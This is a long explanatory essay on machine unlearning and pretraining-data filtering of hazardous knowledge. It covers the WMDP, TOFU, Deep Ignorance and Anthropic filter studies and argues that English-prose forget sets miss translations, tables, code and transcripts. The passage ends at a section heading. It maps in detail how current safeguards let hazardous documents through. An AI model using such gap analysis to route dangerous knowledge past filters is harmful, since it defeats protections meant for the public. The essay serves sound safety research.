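# What English-text forget sets miss: other languages, code, tables, figures and transcripts

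## What a forget set is and how it can miss a source

Large language models learn from large collections of text, usually scraped from the web. Some of that text teaches things a developer would rather the model did not know, such as laboratory methods that make a virus more transmissible, techniques for attacking a power grid, or the private details of someone who once appeared in a news story. Developers have two main ways to prevent or remove this knowledge. With pretraining data filtering, they remove the documents before training starts. With unlearning, they further train a model that has already trained on the documents, aiming to make it behave as if it had never seen them. Both methods require examples of what to remove, and these examples make up the forget set.

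Suppose that a pottery glaze called Orlen blue, invented for this example, only comes out blue if the kiln reaches 1,140 °C, and that a developer wants a model not to know the temperature. The fact appears five times in the training corpus. An English magazine article states it in a full sentence, and a Russian website carries a translation. A table of forty glazes has "Orlen bl." in its first column and "1140" in its sixth. A hobbyist's control script has the number 1140 beside the comment "OB max, don't overshoot". The automatic transcript of a pottery lecture gives the speaker's recommendation as "eleven forty for the or Lynn". A developer who searches the corpus for English prose about Orlen blue will find the article but may well miss the other four documents. Those four are then missed sources, meaning documents that teach the target fact but are missing from the forget set or get past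 the filter.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal statement of the problem. It divides the training data $D$ into a forget set $D_F$ and a retain set $D_R = D \setminus D_F$, which contains everything else. The unlearned model should behave like a model trained on $D_R$ alone. That comparison model has several names ("retrained model", "retain model", "Retrain"), of which "retain-only oracle" is the most descriptive. Building one for a large model takes about as much compute as training the model again, which is why people want unlearning. In practice, developers also use a retain set much smaller than $D_R$, a sample of ordinary text, to preserve the model's other knowledge during unlearning and to check afterwards that it is still there.

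If $D_F$ contains only the English article, then $D_R$ contains the translation, the table, the script and the transcript, and the oracle may have learned the glaze temperature from them. Under this definition, an unlearned model that still answers "1,140" could match its oracle perfectly.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts "gold standard" in quotation marks for a related reason. Retraining removes discrete documents, but it cannot remove what a model infers from those that remain. A model that has read about thirty similar glazes might guess the temperature of this one.

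### How the unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods share a skeleton, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as the sum of a forget term and a retain term:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_R}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the response to it, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain term counts. The retain term is typically the ordinary training loss, so the methods differ mainly in $\ell_f$.

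Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. Ordinary training makes the correct next token more probable; gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set by lowering $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the response, which has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show on a toy classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still produces a gradient of roughly constant size, so the weights keep changing. In their language-model tests the output turned to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference adds the retain term to gradient ascent to counterbalance it.

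A second family borrows from preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response over another. The standard technique there is direct preference optimization (DPO), which works on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps only the rejected half and puts the forget examples in it. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to a forget response, divided by the probability it gave to the same response before unlearning. The loss is then

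$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

The reference model is the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1, when the model being trained still matches the reference model, and shrinks towards 0 as the response becomes improbable. An example therefore has little further effect on the model once it is forgotten. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent.

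Fan and colleagues object to measuring progress against the original model as a reference. That model had memorised some forget examples strongly and others weakly, so they argue that the comparison wastes effort on the weak ones. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models* (2026) describes the SimNPO objective as a direct penalty on the log-probability of the forget response, averaged over the response's tokens, with a margin term.

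Other researchers keep both halves of the DPO pair, with the true answer as the rejected response and some version of "I don't know" as the preferred one. The model learns to say it doesn't know instead of giving the true answer.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer, rather than on its output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and a scale $c$, and update the weights of only three layers to move the activations at one chosen layer towards $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$ on every token of hazardous text. A second loss term keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. The later layers then receive noise whenever the topic is hazardous.

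None of these objectives requires removing the information from the weights. Bogen and colleagues distinguish *removal*, which eliminates the influence of training data on a model's parameters, from *suppression*, which stops a model from outputting certain content. They argue that people who treat the two as interchangeable will expect too much of unlearning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a 2024 post on experiments by its author and Aghyad Deeb, describes a test for removal. They unlearn a set of facts that give no help in guessing one another, fine-tune the model on some of them, and ask it about the rest. If unlearning had removed the information, this fine-tuning should not restore accuracy on the others. No method they tried, including gradient difference and RMU, came close to halving accuracy on those remaining facts.

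Filtering training data protects against relearning better than unlearning does. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology (biology with both benign and harmful uses) from a corpus and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models resisted fine-tuning meant to teach them the removed material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the unlearning-style safeguards in the comparison withstood. They could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

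### What WMDP and TOFU can measure

Two public tests dominate this research, and they answer different questions.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues had experts write questions about knowledge that precedes, resembles or forms part of dangerous knowledge, so that the set could be published without serving as a manual. It comes with forget and retain corpora for biology and cybersecurity. The unlearning method RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25% on either. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only one point, but the model also lost most of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

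A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to help with an attack. A high score is weaker evidence of danger. Li and colleagues point out that the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A high score may not even reflect knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. So they also tested on 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the choices alone, and on a version that scores each answer separately without showing the model the alternatives.

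Even with cleaned questions, nobody could build an exact retain-only oracle for WMDP, because the knowledge it tests is real and came from an unknown number of documents in an ordinary training corpus. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are about as close as anyone has come.

*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by using invented knowledge. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned a model on all 200, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the facts appear nowhere else, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors is a true oracle, and it takes little compute to train.

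The comparison runs as follows. For each question about a forgotten author, compute the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct one. Collect these "truth ratios" for the unlearned model and for the oracle, and test statistically whether the two distributions differ. The p-value is the score, and a high one means that the test cannot tell the models apart. When the task was to forget just two authors, none of the four baseline methods reached even the conventional 0.05, including after ten passes through the data. (NPO came later and did considerably better on the larger forget sets.)

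TOFU can show whether a model has completely forgotten facts when the experimenter planted every source of them, but not whether a developer would have found those sources. Maini and colleagues say explicitly that real unlearning requires first finding a forget set and then carrying out the unlearning, and that TOFU provides the forget set and tests only the second step.

### A missed document and incomplete transfer

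That division separates two failures that discussions of "incomplete" forget sets tend to run together.

In the first case, nobody finds the document. O'Brien and colleagues show how this happens in a filter. Their first stage checks each document against a blocklist of key terms, and a document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training corpus. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way. A blocklist for the glaze, drawn up from the English article, might hold "Orlen blue", "glaze" and "kiln". The Russian page contains none of these strings. The script might contain only "kiln", once, so it would pass too. The lecture transcript probably mentions both glazes and kilns and would go on to the second stage, where a trained classifier decides. The model trains on whatever gets through, and the developer has no later step at which to notice.

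This is the main problem for a filter, because a filter acts only on the documents it flags. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested the effect of partial discovery on image classifiers. They corrupted 1% of the training images, either by adding a small white patch and a false label or by swapping labels between two classes, then revealed only a fraction of the corrupted images to the developer. Retraining from scratch without the revealed images, which is equivalent to filtering them out, did not undo the damage even when 80% of the corrupted images were revealed. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise concludes that a naively retrained model is not a gold standard for unlearning if the retain set still contains bad data.

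It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. A white patch in the same corner of every poisoned image is easy to learn from a few examples, unlike a laboratory protocol spread over two Russian papers and a table, so the 80% figure should not be used as a target for filters. The logic still applies, though, because a model keeps learning from the documents left behind.

In the second failure, the forget set includes the English article, and the model learns to answer an English question about Orlen blue with "I don't know". It still answers "1140" when asked the same question in Russian. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) produced this failure under controlled conditions in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* by translating TOFU into four more languages. One of their models learned about TOFU's invented authors in Russian and scored 95 out of 100 on Russian questions about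 the authors it was meant to forget. Unlearning those authors with English examples lowered that score by about 10 points, while Russian examples lowered it by 90, even though the forget set contained every fact both times. Unlearning transferred better between other pairs of languages, but this example shows that a developer can include a fact in the forget set and still fail to remove it from the model.

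Both failures can affect unlearning, but the first affects it differently, because a filter has to catch every relevant document while an unlearning method needs only enough examples to steer the model away from the topic. Li and colleagues designed RMU to generalise from a sample, the forget corpus, to the rest of the hazardous domain. They present this as an answer to the problem Goel and colleagues raised.

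The WMDP scores are weaker evidence than they seem that unlearning reaches facts missing from the forget set. RMU never trains on the test questions, but its biology forget corpus consists of papers that the question writers had drawn on, so the drop in biology scores shows forgetting of material the corpus covered. Suppose the pottery lecturer also mentioned that Orlen blue cracks if the kiln cools too fast, and no other document includes this. A forget set of English articles then does not contain the fact in any form, and the developer can only hope that the damage to related knowledge spreads far enough to remove it. The losses in introductory virology show that the damage does spread, but also that it reaches knowledge the developer would want to keep.

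The two failures require different evidence. To measure how often a forget set misses documents, we need to know what training corpora contain, what share of the hazardous documents a filter finds in each language and format (its recall), and how many missed documents are enough for a model to learn anything from them. An unlearning benchmark with a ready-made forget set cannot provide any of this information.

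Testing whether unlearning transfers across languages and formats requires planted facts with known sources. The test applies unlearning in one language or format and asks questions in the others. It also needs a retain-only oracle, a model trained only on the data to be kept, to show how much of the gap between the original model and the oracle remains. A model trained on the open web is poorly suited to this test. If it answers in Russian after unlearning in English, the forget set may have covered the fact without the unlearning carrying over to Russian, or it may never have contained the fact, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

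## How published forget sets and filters were built

Few researchers have assembled collections of hazardous documents, because experts must choose the documents, other experts must check that publishing them does no harm, and the work is expensive. Li and colleagues put the cost of WMDP at more than $200,000. Later researchers have therefore reused WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues built a pretraining filter from its biology papers. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) turned its questions into test documents for their own filters in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Material missing from WMDP was likely to be missing from this later work too.

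### The WMDP corpora

The biology forget set contains 24,453 papers from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical research, including the papers from which experts wrote the WMDP biology questions. For the retain set, Li and colleagues sampled papers from across general biology, removed any that were already in the forget set, and used keywords for the hazardous topics to exclude more, which left 66,360 papers. The keywords set the boundary between hazardous and ordinary biology, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the list is not public, and neither is the record of which question came from which paper. An outsider therefore can't easily tell how often the forget set covers the fact behind a question.

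These are long technical documents. The average paper has about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), judging by the amount of text O'Brien and colleagues report for two passes through the forget set, so the set holds full articles and not just abstracts. PubMed's papers are mostly in English. The collection seems unlikely to include news stories, recorded lectures or forum posts.

Li and colleagues hardly used the biology retain papers in their own work. They used Wikipedia articles instead, because their unlearning method worked better when the retain text differed clearly from the forget text. Training on closely related biology tended to restore the knowledge the model had just lost. They released the biology retain set for others, and it has since been a useful source of harmless examples for training filters.

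The cybersecurity corpora came from GitHub, so they can contain code as well as prose. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for phrases such as "fuzzing tutorial", "binary exploitation", "firmware extraction", "firewall bypass" and "clock glitching". They then used Mixtral, an open-weight language model, to rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much usable detail it gave on offensive hacking, and kept only passages that scored 9 or higher. For the retain set, they searched for "databases", "operating systems", "web development" and similar terms.

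All those search phrases are in English. The search would find a Chinese tutorial on firmware extraction only if its author had also used the English phrase. Programmers do this fairly often, so the search probably found some material in other languages by accident. The rating step also narrows the corpus, because Mixtral was prompted to mark down any passage that lacked enough detail *by itself* to carry out an attack. This excludes documents that supply only one piece of a procedure. The rule is reasonable for choosing unlearning examples, where a clear sample of the topic may be enough, but a filter built on it would leave those pieces in the training data for a model to combine.

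There is no forget set for chemistry. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions, but they doubted that unlearning the subject would help enough to justify the damage to a model's general abilities.

They also released practice corpora for testing unlearning on three harmless subjects: economics, law and physics. The text came from openly licensed textbooks, cut into paragraph-length chunks. They removed contents pages, indexes and most of the equations and exercises. This ordinary text cleaning unintentionally left the physics forget set without most of its equations. Even so, an early version of their unlearning method, trained on this text, lowered the Zephyr model's score on physics questions from 38.8% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But those were multiple-choice questions in English prose, which can't show whether the model could still complete a derivation.

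### The Deep Ignorance filter, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues built the most fully documented filter for hazardous knowledge. They applied it to about 410 million web documents and a smaller, more carefully chosen set for annealing, the last phase of training. Running a large language model on all of these documents would have taken too much computation, so they began with string matching and ran a small classifier only on the documents it flagged. The whole procedure, including preparing the classifier's training data, added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the model.

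To make the blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues first gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the 15,231 forget-set papers assigned to training the filter and prompted it to list the specialised terms in each. (Their main text gives the number as 24,453, the whole forget set, but the more detailed description in the appendix gives 15,231.) Their prompt covered organisms, compounds, diseases, methods and technical abbreviations, and excluded common English words and terms that the Covid-19 pandemic had brought into everyday use.

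Next, Llama screened each term individually and discarded those with no relevance to biological risk. The researchers then compared the hazardous papers with the general biology papers and kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the hazardous papers, which left 6,178 terms. A published random sample of 100 includes species ("aedes albopictus"), laboratory supplies ("dulbecco's modified eagle medium"), mutations ("pb2-627k") and fairly ordinary phrases such as "viral evolution" and "replication capacity".

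O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, or 8.42% of the web documents. Their weak filter used the same rule for the main training phase but added a classifier for the annealing data, so that it could keep harmless documents that the rule alone would remove.

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a comparatively small encoder, which is a type of model that turns text into numbers a program can sort into categories. It reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set that threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. A document can therefore be removed because of a chunk that the classifier rates as very probably harmless.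 With the classifier used throughout and the threshold at 0.5, the filter removed only 2.02% of the annealing documents instead of about 5%.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, 67,517 hazardous and 130,667 harmless. Only 15,231 of the hazardous documents were original papers. The team added the rest because, by their account, their labels came almost entirely from scientific papers, and a classifier trained on papers might fail to recognise the same knowledge in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They took three measures to address this.

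They began by having a smaller Llama model rewrite every hazardous paper three times, as a lecture, an exam and an article, which added 45,801 documents. These rewrites vary the style much more than the content. For the lectures, they prompted the model to use a conversational tone, rhetorical questions and hints of slides changing, but to keep all technical terminology and numerical data. An automatic transcript of a real lecture can garble both. The transcript of the glaze lecture in the earlier example read "eleven forty for the or Lynn", whereas a lecture rewritten from the magazine article would have included "1,140 °C" and "Orlen blue". None of the three formats is a table, a script or a translation.

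The second measure was to add documents from other fields as harmless examples, including the WMDP cybersecurity forget set and the practice corpora. This makes sense for a biology filter, which should leave a hacking tutorial alone because it contains no virology. But it also meant that much of the code-like text in the classifier's training data was labeled "harmless", and a biological procedure written as a script looks similar. It is unclear whether the classifier learned to treat code-like text as harmless, though the documents it removed in practice suggest that it did not do so consistently.

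Finally, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama label about 75,000 ordinary web documents, of which it judged about 8,500 hazardous. This is the most useful of the three measures, since the filter would later have to sort documents like these. But they chose the sample from documents that the blocklist had already caught, so it could not include a hazardous page that used none of the 6,178 terms.

That choice also affects how much the published recall figures mean. On held-out papers and their rewrites, the blocklist found 98.02% of the hazardous documents. With the labelled web documents added to the test, recall rose slightly, to 98.21%. It had to rise. The first test contains 9,782 hazardous documents and the second adds 1,027 from the web, all of which the blocklist had found before anyone labelled them. Counting every one as a success gives

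$$\frac{0.9802 \times 9{,}782 + 1{,}027}{9{,}782 + 1{,}027} = 98.21\%,$$

which is exactly the reported figure. The 98% is good evidence that keywords from some PubMed papers will catch other PubMed papers on the same topics. It also covers rewrites, two of whose three prompts told the model to keep the keywords. About hazardous web pages in general it provides almost no information.

O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure the filter's performance on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They infer that the filter must have caught enough of the relevant documents because the filtered models scored close to chance on the WMDP biology questions. That inference is fair for knowledge that a model learns from an English corpus and that English questions test.

 

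The English filter cannot extend to other languages. The experiment did not need it to, because its main corpus, DCLM, is an English-language web collection. A developer who applied the filter to a multilingual corpus would be using it for something its makers never tested.

Most of the removed documents came from scientific papers, but random samples of what the weak filter took out of the annealing data also include a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, a programmer's question about protecting compiled code, and an English-to-French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many translation exercises in one of their sources may have caused false alarms, because the classifier had trained only on English text. With a threshold as low as 0.0105, the filter can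 remove a document merely because the classifier is uncertain about an unfamiliar kind of text. An English-trained classifier may therefore make both kinds of error in other languages, for example discarding harmless French and keeping hazardous French, and nobody has measured how often this one makes either.

### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They compared six classification methods, which range from using very little compute to using a great deal.

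The filter that takes the least compute is a string match, which scores a document by how densely it mentions named entities from a list of those that warrant caution. Next is fastText, a simple classifier that learns from words and pairs of neighbouring words. Holdout loss compares how well two language models predict a document, one ordinary and one specialised in harmful CBRN text. If the specialised model predicts the document much better, the document probably resembles the harmful text. Chen and colleagues produced the specialised model in two ways, by fine-tuning it on harmful documents and by placing such documents in its prompt.

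The remaining methods use a "constitution", a written description of the content to flag. The prompted version gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet the constitution and has it check each document against it. The fine-tuned version trains a much smaller model on labelled examples to flag the same content.

To compare the methods they needed labelled documents, and they had none. So they generated them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents, and a version of the same model without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues scored the methods by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that really are harmful:

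$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The prompted classifier came first with 0.96 and the fine-tuned one second with 0.94. (They left the string match out of this comparison, since it was only meant to catch some kinds of harm.)

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have been too expensive, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier for the full scan and tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step. The prompted classifier had been the best method on the synthetic documents, but adding it to the real filter cancelled the benefit of filtering. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Adding the string match to the fine-tuned classifier brought no consistent gain either, perhaps because the fine-tuned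 classifier already caught most of the documents containing the names it searched for.

Their main explanation is that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier to learn from examples. Either way, a high score on a test set can be misleading. The synthetic documents and most of the web pages presumably shared a language, yet the difference in genre alone seems to have made the top-scoring classifier unhelpful. A Japanese patent or the transcript of a Portuguese lecture differs more from a model's answer to an exam question than an English web page does.

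Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone reduced accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin over chance. Scores on harmless science, prose and code did not fall significantly. The drop suggests that the filter caught some relevant material, but it is a poor guide to recall. WMDP supplied the questions for both the synthetic test documents and the final evaluation, so neither would reveal a gap in WMDP's coverage. Chen and colleagues also read samples of what the classifier had flagged and found that the samples matched the information they wanted to remove. This checked the classifier's precision, but to find what it missed they would have had to read samples of what it let through.

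### What laboratories disclose

The two filters above come from research publications, but much less is public about the filters for the models people actually use. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how, how much, or how well it worked. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its open-weight model by reusing earlier CBRN filters. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind the Deep Ignorance filter, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

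The 2026 documents are no more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers filtering in one sentence of its section on data and training, and the only purpose it gives is reducing personal information. The corresponding passage in OpenAI's 2025 system card for *GPT-5* was longer and mentioned safety classifiers for harmful or sensitive content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but doesn't specify what the classification was for.

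Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for details of data processing, and the training dataset entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) names Gemini 3.6 Flash as the model's basis. Where Google does describe the processing, as in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it lists deduplication and "safety filtering" in general terms.

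OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form required by European law, gives the most detailed account of what goes into a current model. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including source code; more than a billion images, including diagrams; and more than a million hours each of audio and video, some of it in the form of transcripts and captions. OpenAI describes the languages as "multilingual, with strong English coverage" and says that it generates synthetic data for languages and formats in which specialised material is scarce. Such a corpus could contain every type of missed source in the glaze example.

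The same summary says that OpenAI filtered each type of data for quality and safety. It says the measures against illegal content may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Neither the summary nor the passages on training data in the other 2026 documents give recall figures for the whole corpus or for any language or format.

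The companies' silence is weak evidence about what they do. A company with a strong multilingual model could fine-tune it into a filter that works nearly as well on Russian text as on English, and might see no reason to tell its competitors. But outsiders have no figures to check this, and the two filters they can examine were developed with English material.

### Why these pipelines favour English prose

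The bias toward English builds up because each stage of a pipeline takes its material from the stage before, not because any of the researchers decided on principle to ignore other languages.

The seed documents for the Deep Ignorance filter are mostly English research papers. Llama extracts keywords from them, so the keywords are English research vocabulary. These keywords determine which web documents Llama labels to train the classifier. The classifier starts from ModernBERT, which was trained mainly on English text and code, so it would have had trouble with Russian even with Russian labels. The test documents come from the same papers or from web pages found with the same keywords. Finally, the trained model answers English questions that experts wrote from papers in the original collection.

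A failure in another language would not show up at any of these points. If the tests had come from a different source, a low score might have prompted someone to add Russian keywords. Instead, the filter can get excellent scores on every measurement while its performance outside English remains unknown.

Format causes much the same problems. Keyword matching depends on the subject's full name appearing in the text, but a spreadsheet column may be headed only "Orlen bl." Classifiers that score whole documents also have trouble when the hazardous part is one row of a long table. Splitting documents into chunks, as O'Brien and colleagues did, helps somewhat. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, which reduced unwanted capabilities as much as document filtering did, with less damage to the wanted ones. That could make aggressive filtering more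 practical in languages and formats where the classifier is unsure, since a false alarm would remove a few tokens instead of a document. However, a token filter trained on labeled English prose would still have the same blind spots.

The keyword stage is arguably less monolingual than it looks. Scientific names of species are the same in Spanish, German and Polish, as are most gene symbols, names of viral strains and chemical formulae. Authors writing in Russian or Chinese often leave these in Latin letters. Many papers in other languages also have an English abstract and a list of English references. The filter needs only two matches, so a Spanish paper that mentions *Ixodes ricinus* (a tick) and phleboviruses, both of which are in the published sample, could well go on to review.

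The same sample shows the limits of the argument. The cell line's name in "bhk-t7 cells" would stay the same in translation, but a Spanish author would write "células BHK-T7", and a search for the exact English phrase would miss it. "Memory b cells", "newcastle disease virus" and "viral assembly" would not appear at all. Even "in situ hybridisation" matches only the British spelling, unless the American one is also on the list. The shared vocabulary is also typical of formal research writing, whereas someone explaining a technique in a video or on a forum is more likely to use everyday names, and an automatic transcript may garble the Latin ones. So the argument is strongest for foreign-language research papers and much weaker for the other sources a forget set tends to miss. A document that matches still goes to the classifier, which has to detect the hazard in a language it wasn't trained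 to classify.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little of this an overall score would reveal. For each language $\ell$, let $s_\ell$ be its share of the hazardous documents, $k_\ell$ the fraction of them that the blocklist flags, and $c_\ell$ the fraction of flagged hazardous documents that the classifier goes on to remove. Overall recall is then

$$R = \sum_\ell s_\ell \, k_\ell \, c_\ell$$

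Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous documents, 900 in English and 100 in other languages. The blocklist flags 90% of the English documents, and the classifier removes 95% of those flagged. In the other languages, the blocklist flags 20% and the classifier removes 50% of those flagged.

| | English | Other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the blocklist | 810 | 20 | 830 |
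| Removed by the classifier | about 770 | 10 | about 780 |
| Left in the training data | about 130 | 90 | about 220 |
| Recall | 85.5% | 10% | 78% |

A developer who tests the filter only in English finds that it catches 85.5% of hazardous documents. The filter misses nine out of ten hazardous documents in other languages, but a test on a representative mixture obscures this because the overall catch rate is still 78%, which looks like a modest decline. Those languages supply 10% of the hazardous documents but about 41% of those that remain after filtering.

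Of three possible improvements, bringing the other languages up to the English level would raise overall recall the most, to 85.5%. A perfect English classifier would raise it by only four points, to 82%, and leave recall in the other languages at 10%. Dropping the classifier and removing everything the blocklist flags, as the strong filter does, would raise overall recall to 83% and double recall outside English, to 20%, but would also discard many more harmless documents.

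Real figures could be better or worse than these. The foreign documents that reach the classifier probably have English abstracts and many Latin terms, so it may recognise them more easily than the invented 50% implies. But if 30% of the hazardous documents were in other languages instead of 10%, overall recall would fall to 63% with the same filter. The share in other languages depends on the corpus, and neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues estimate it.

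## What training corpora contain besides English prose

Measuring the share of hazardous documents in languages other than English requires searching the training data, which few developers publish. The Swiss model Apertus is an exception. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on about 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with roughly 40% of the data non-English. Apertus's developers also released the scripts for rebuilding the corpus.

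### Chemical terms in eight languages

*Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a full-text index of 8.6 trillion tokens of Apertus training data. About 4.8 trillion of these tokens come from English web pages selected for educational value, 3.6 trillion come from web pages in other languages, and most of the rest are code. The indexing software removes web markup, capitalization and accents, then records which documents contain each word, so a query can find every document with a given word or phrase without reading the corpus again. Building and searching the index took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the model.

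In one search, they counted how many documents in each of eight languages contained at least one of 17 chemical terms from a book on chemical warfare agents.

| Language | Documents with at least one term (millions) |
|---|---|
| English | 2.96 |
| German | 0.58 |
| Italian | 0.23 |
| Spanish | 0.22 |
| Portuguese | 0.22 |
| French | 0.12 |
| Dutch | 0.12 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 0.04 |

The seven languages other than English account for 1.53 million of the 4.49 million documents, or 34%. The worked example of a two-stage filter assumed a share of 10%. At 34%, the same invented filter's overall recall would fall from 78% to about 60%.

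That calculation counts every keyword hit as a hazardous document, which it usually isn't. A page that names a chemical may be a safety notice, a news report or a school lesson. As Altemir Mariñas and colleagues point out, chemicals familiar to the general public dominate the totals, and most pages that mention them have nothing to do with making weapons. But they also found substantial numbers of rare terms outside English that they consider unequivocally connected to the synthesis of chemical weapons. Some of those pages may be histories or legal texts, but a rare term is much better evidence of specialised content than a common one.

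Duplicate pages could also distort the 34%. For 20 widely used languages, the Apertus data deliberately includes up to eight copies of pages that appear many times on the web. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the main European-language part of the index, which made up about 68% of it. It is unclear whether they counted the chemical terms before or after this step. If they counted before, and if the hits in other languages repeat as often as everything else in that part, the seven languages would contain only about 0.49 million distinct documents, and their share would be around 14%, assuming few repeats in English.

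Other limits push the estimate the opposite way. The researchers chose languages that people in Switzerland were likely to use for such searches, so the count leaves out Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and more than 1,800 others. It also covers only chemistry, and a similar search for virology or hacking terms might give quite a different split. Nor does it separate tables, code or transcripts from prose.

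### Corpora that discard other languages

Many corpora contain far less non-English text than Apertus's because their developers remove it. They usually do this with a language identifier, a small classifier that estimates the probability that a page is in each language. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, describe the rule for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open model Olmo 3. A page stays if its estimated probability of being English exceeds 0.65 and it contains at least two English stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". The researchers ran Dolma 3's filters on a sample of web pages with comment sections, and about 60% of the pages that reached this step failed it.

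A filter's weakness in Russian matters much less for a model trained on such a corpus, because the corpus contains little Russian for the filter to miss. Some Russian remains because the language identifier scores each page as a whole and can pass a long English page that contains a few paragraphs of Russian.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the 23.8 trillion tokens used to train Beam, a model from the company Reflection. English web pages supplied 35% of the tokens, code another 35%, science and engineering material 24%, and web pages in other languages only 5%. The 5% may be an undercount, because Reflection's classifiers pulled out pages on mathematics, code and science before the remaining pages went to the language identifier. A chemistry page in Portuguese could therefore have been counted as science.

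According to the same report, Beam trained on each science token an average of 2.1 times and each code token an average of 2.3 times, but on only about 70% of the available multilingual web text. A hazardous technical document that got past a filter would probably have appeared twice in training.

The language gap varies between models and could be large for Apertus but small for Beam. The format gap is harder to avoid because the science category consists largely of papers, manuals and textbooks, which are full of tables and figures.

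### From a paper's tables to training text

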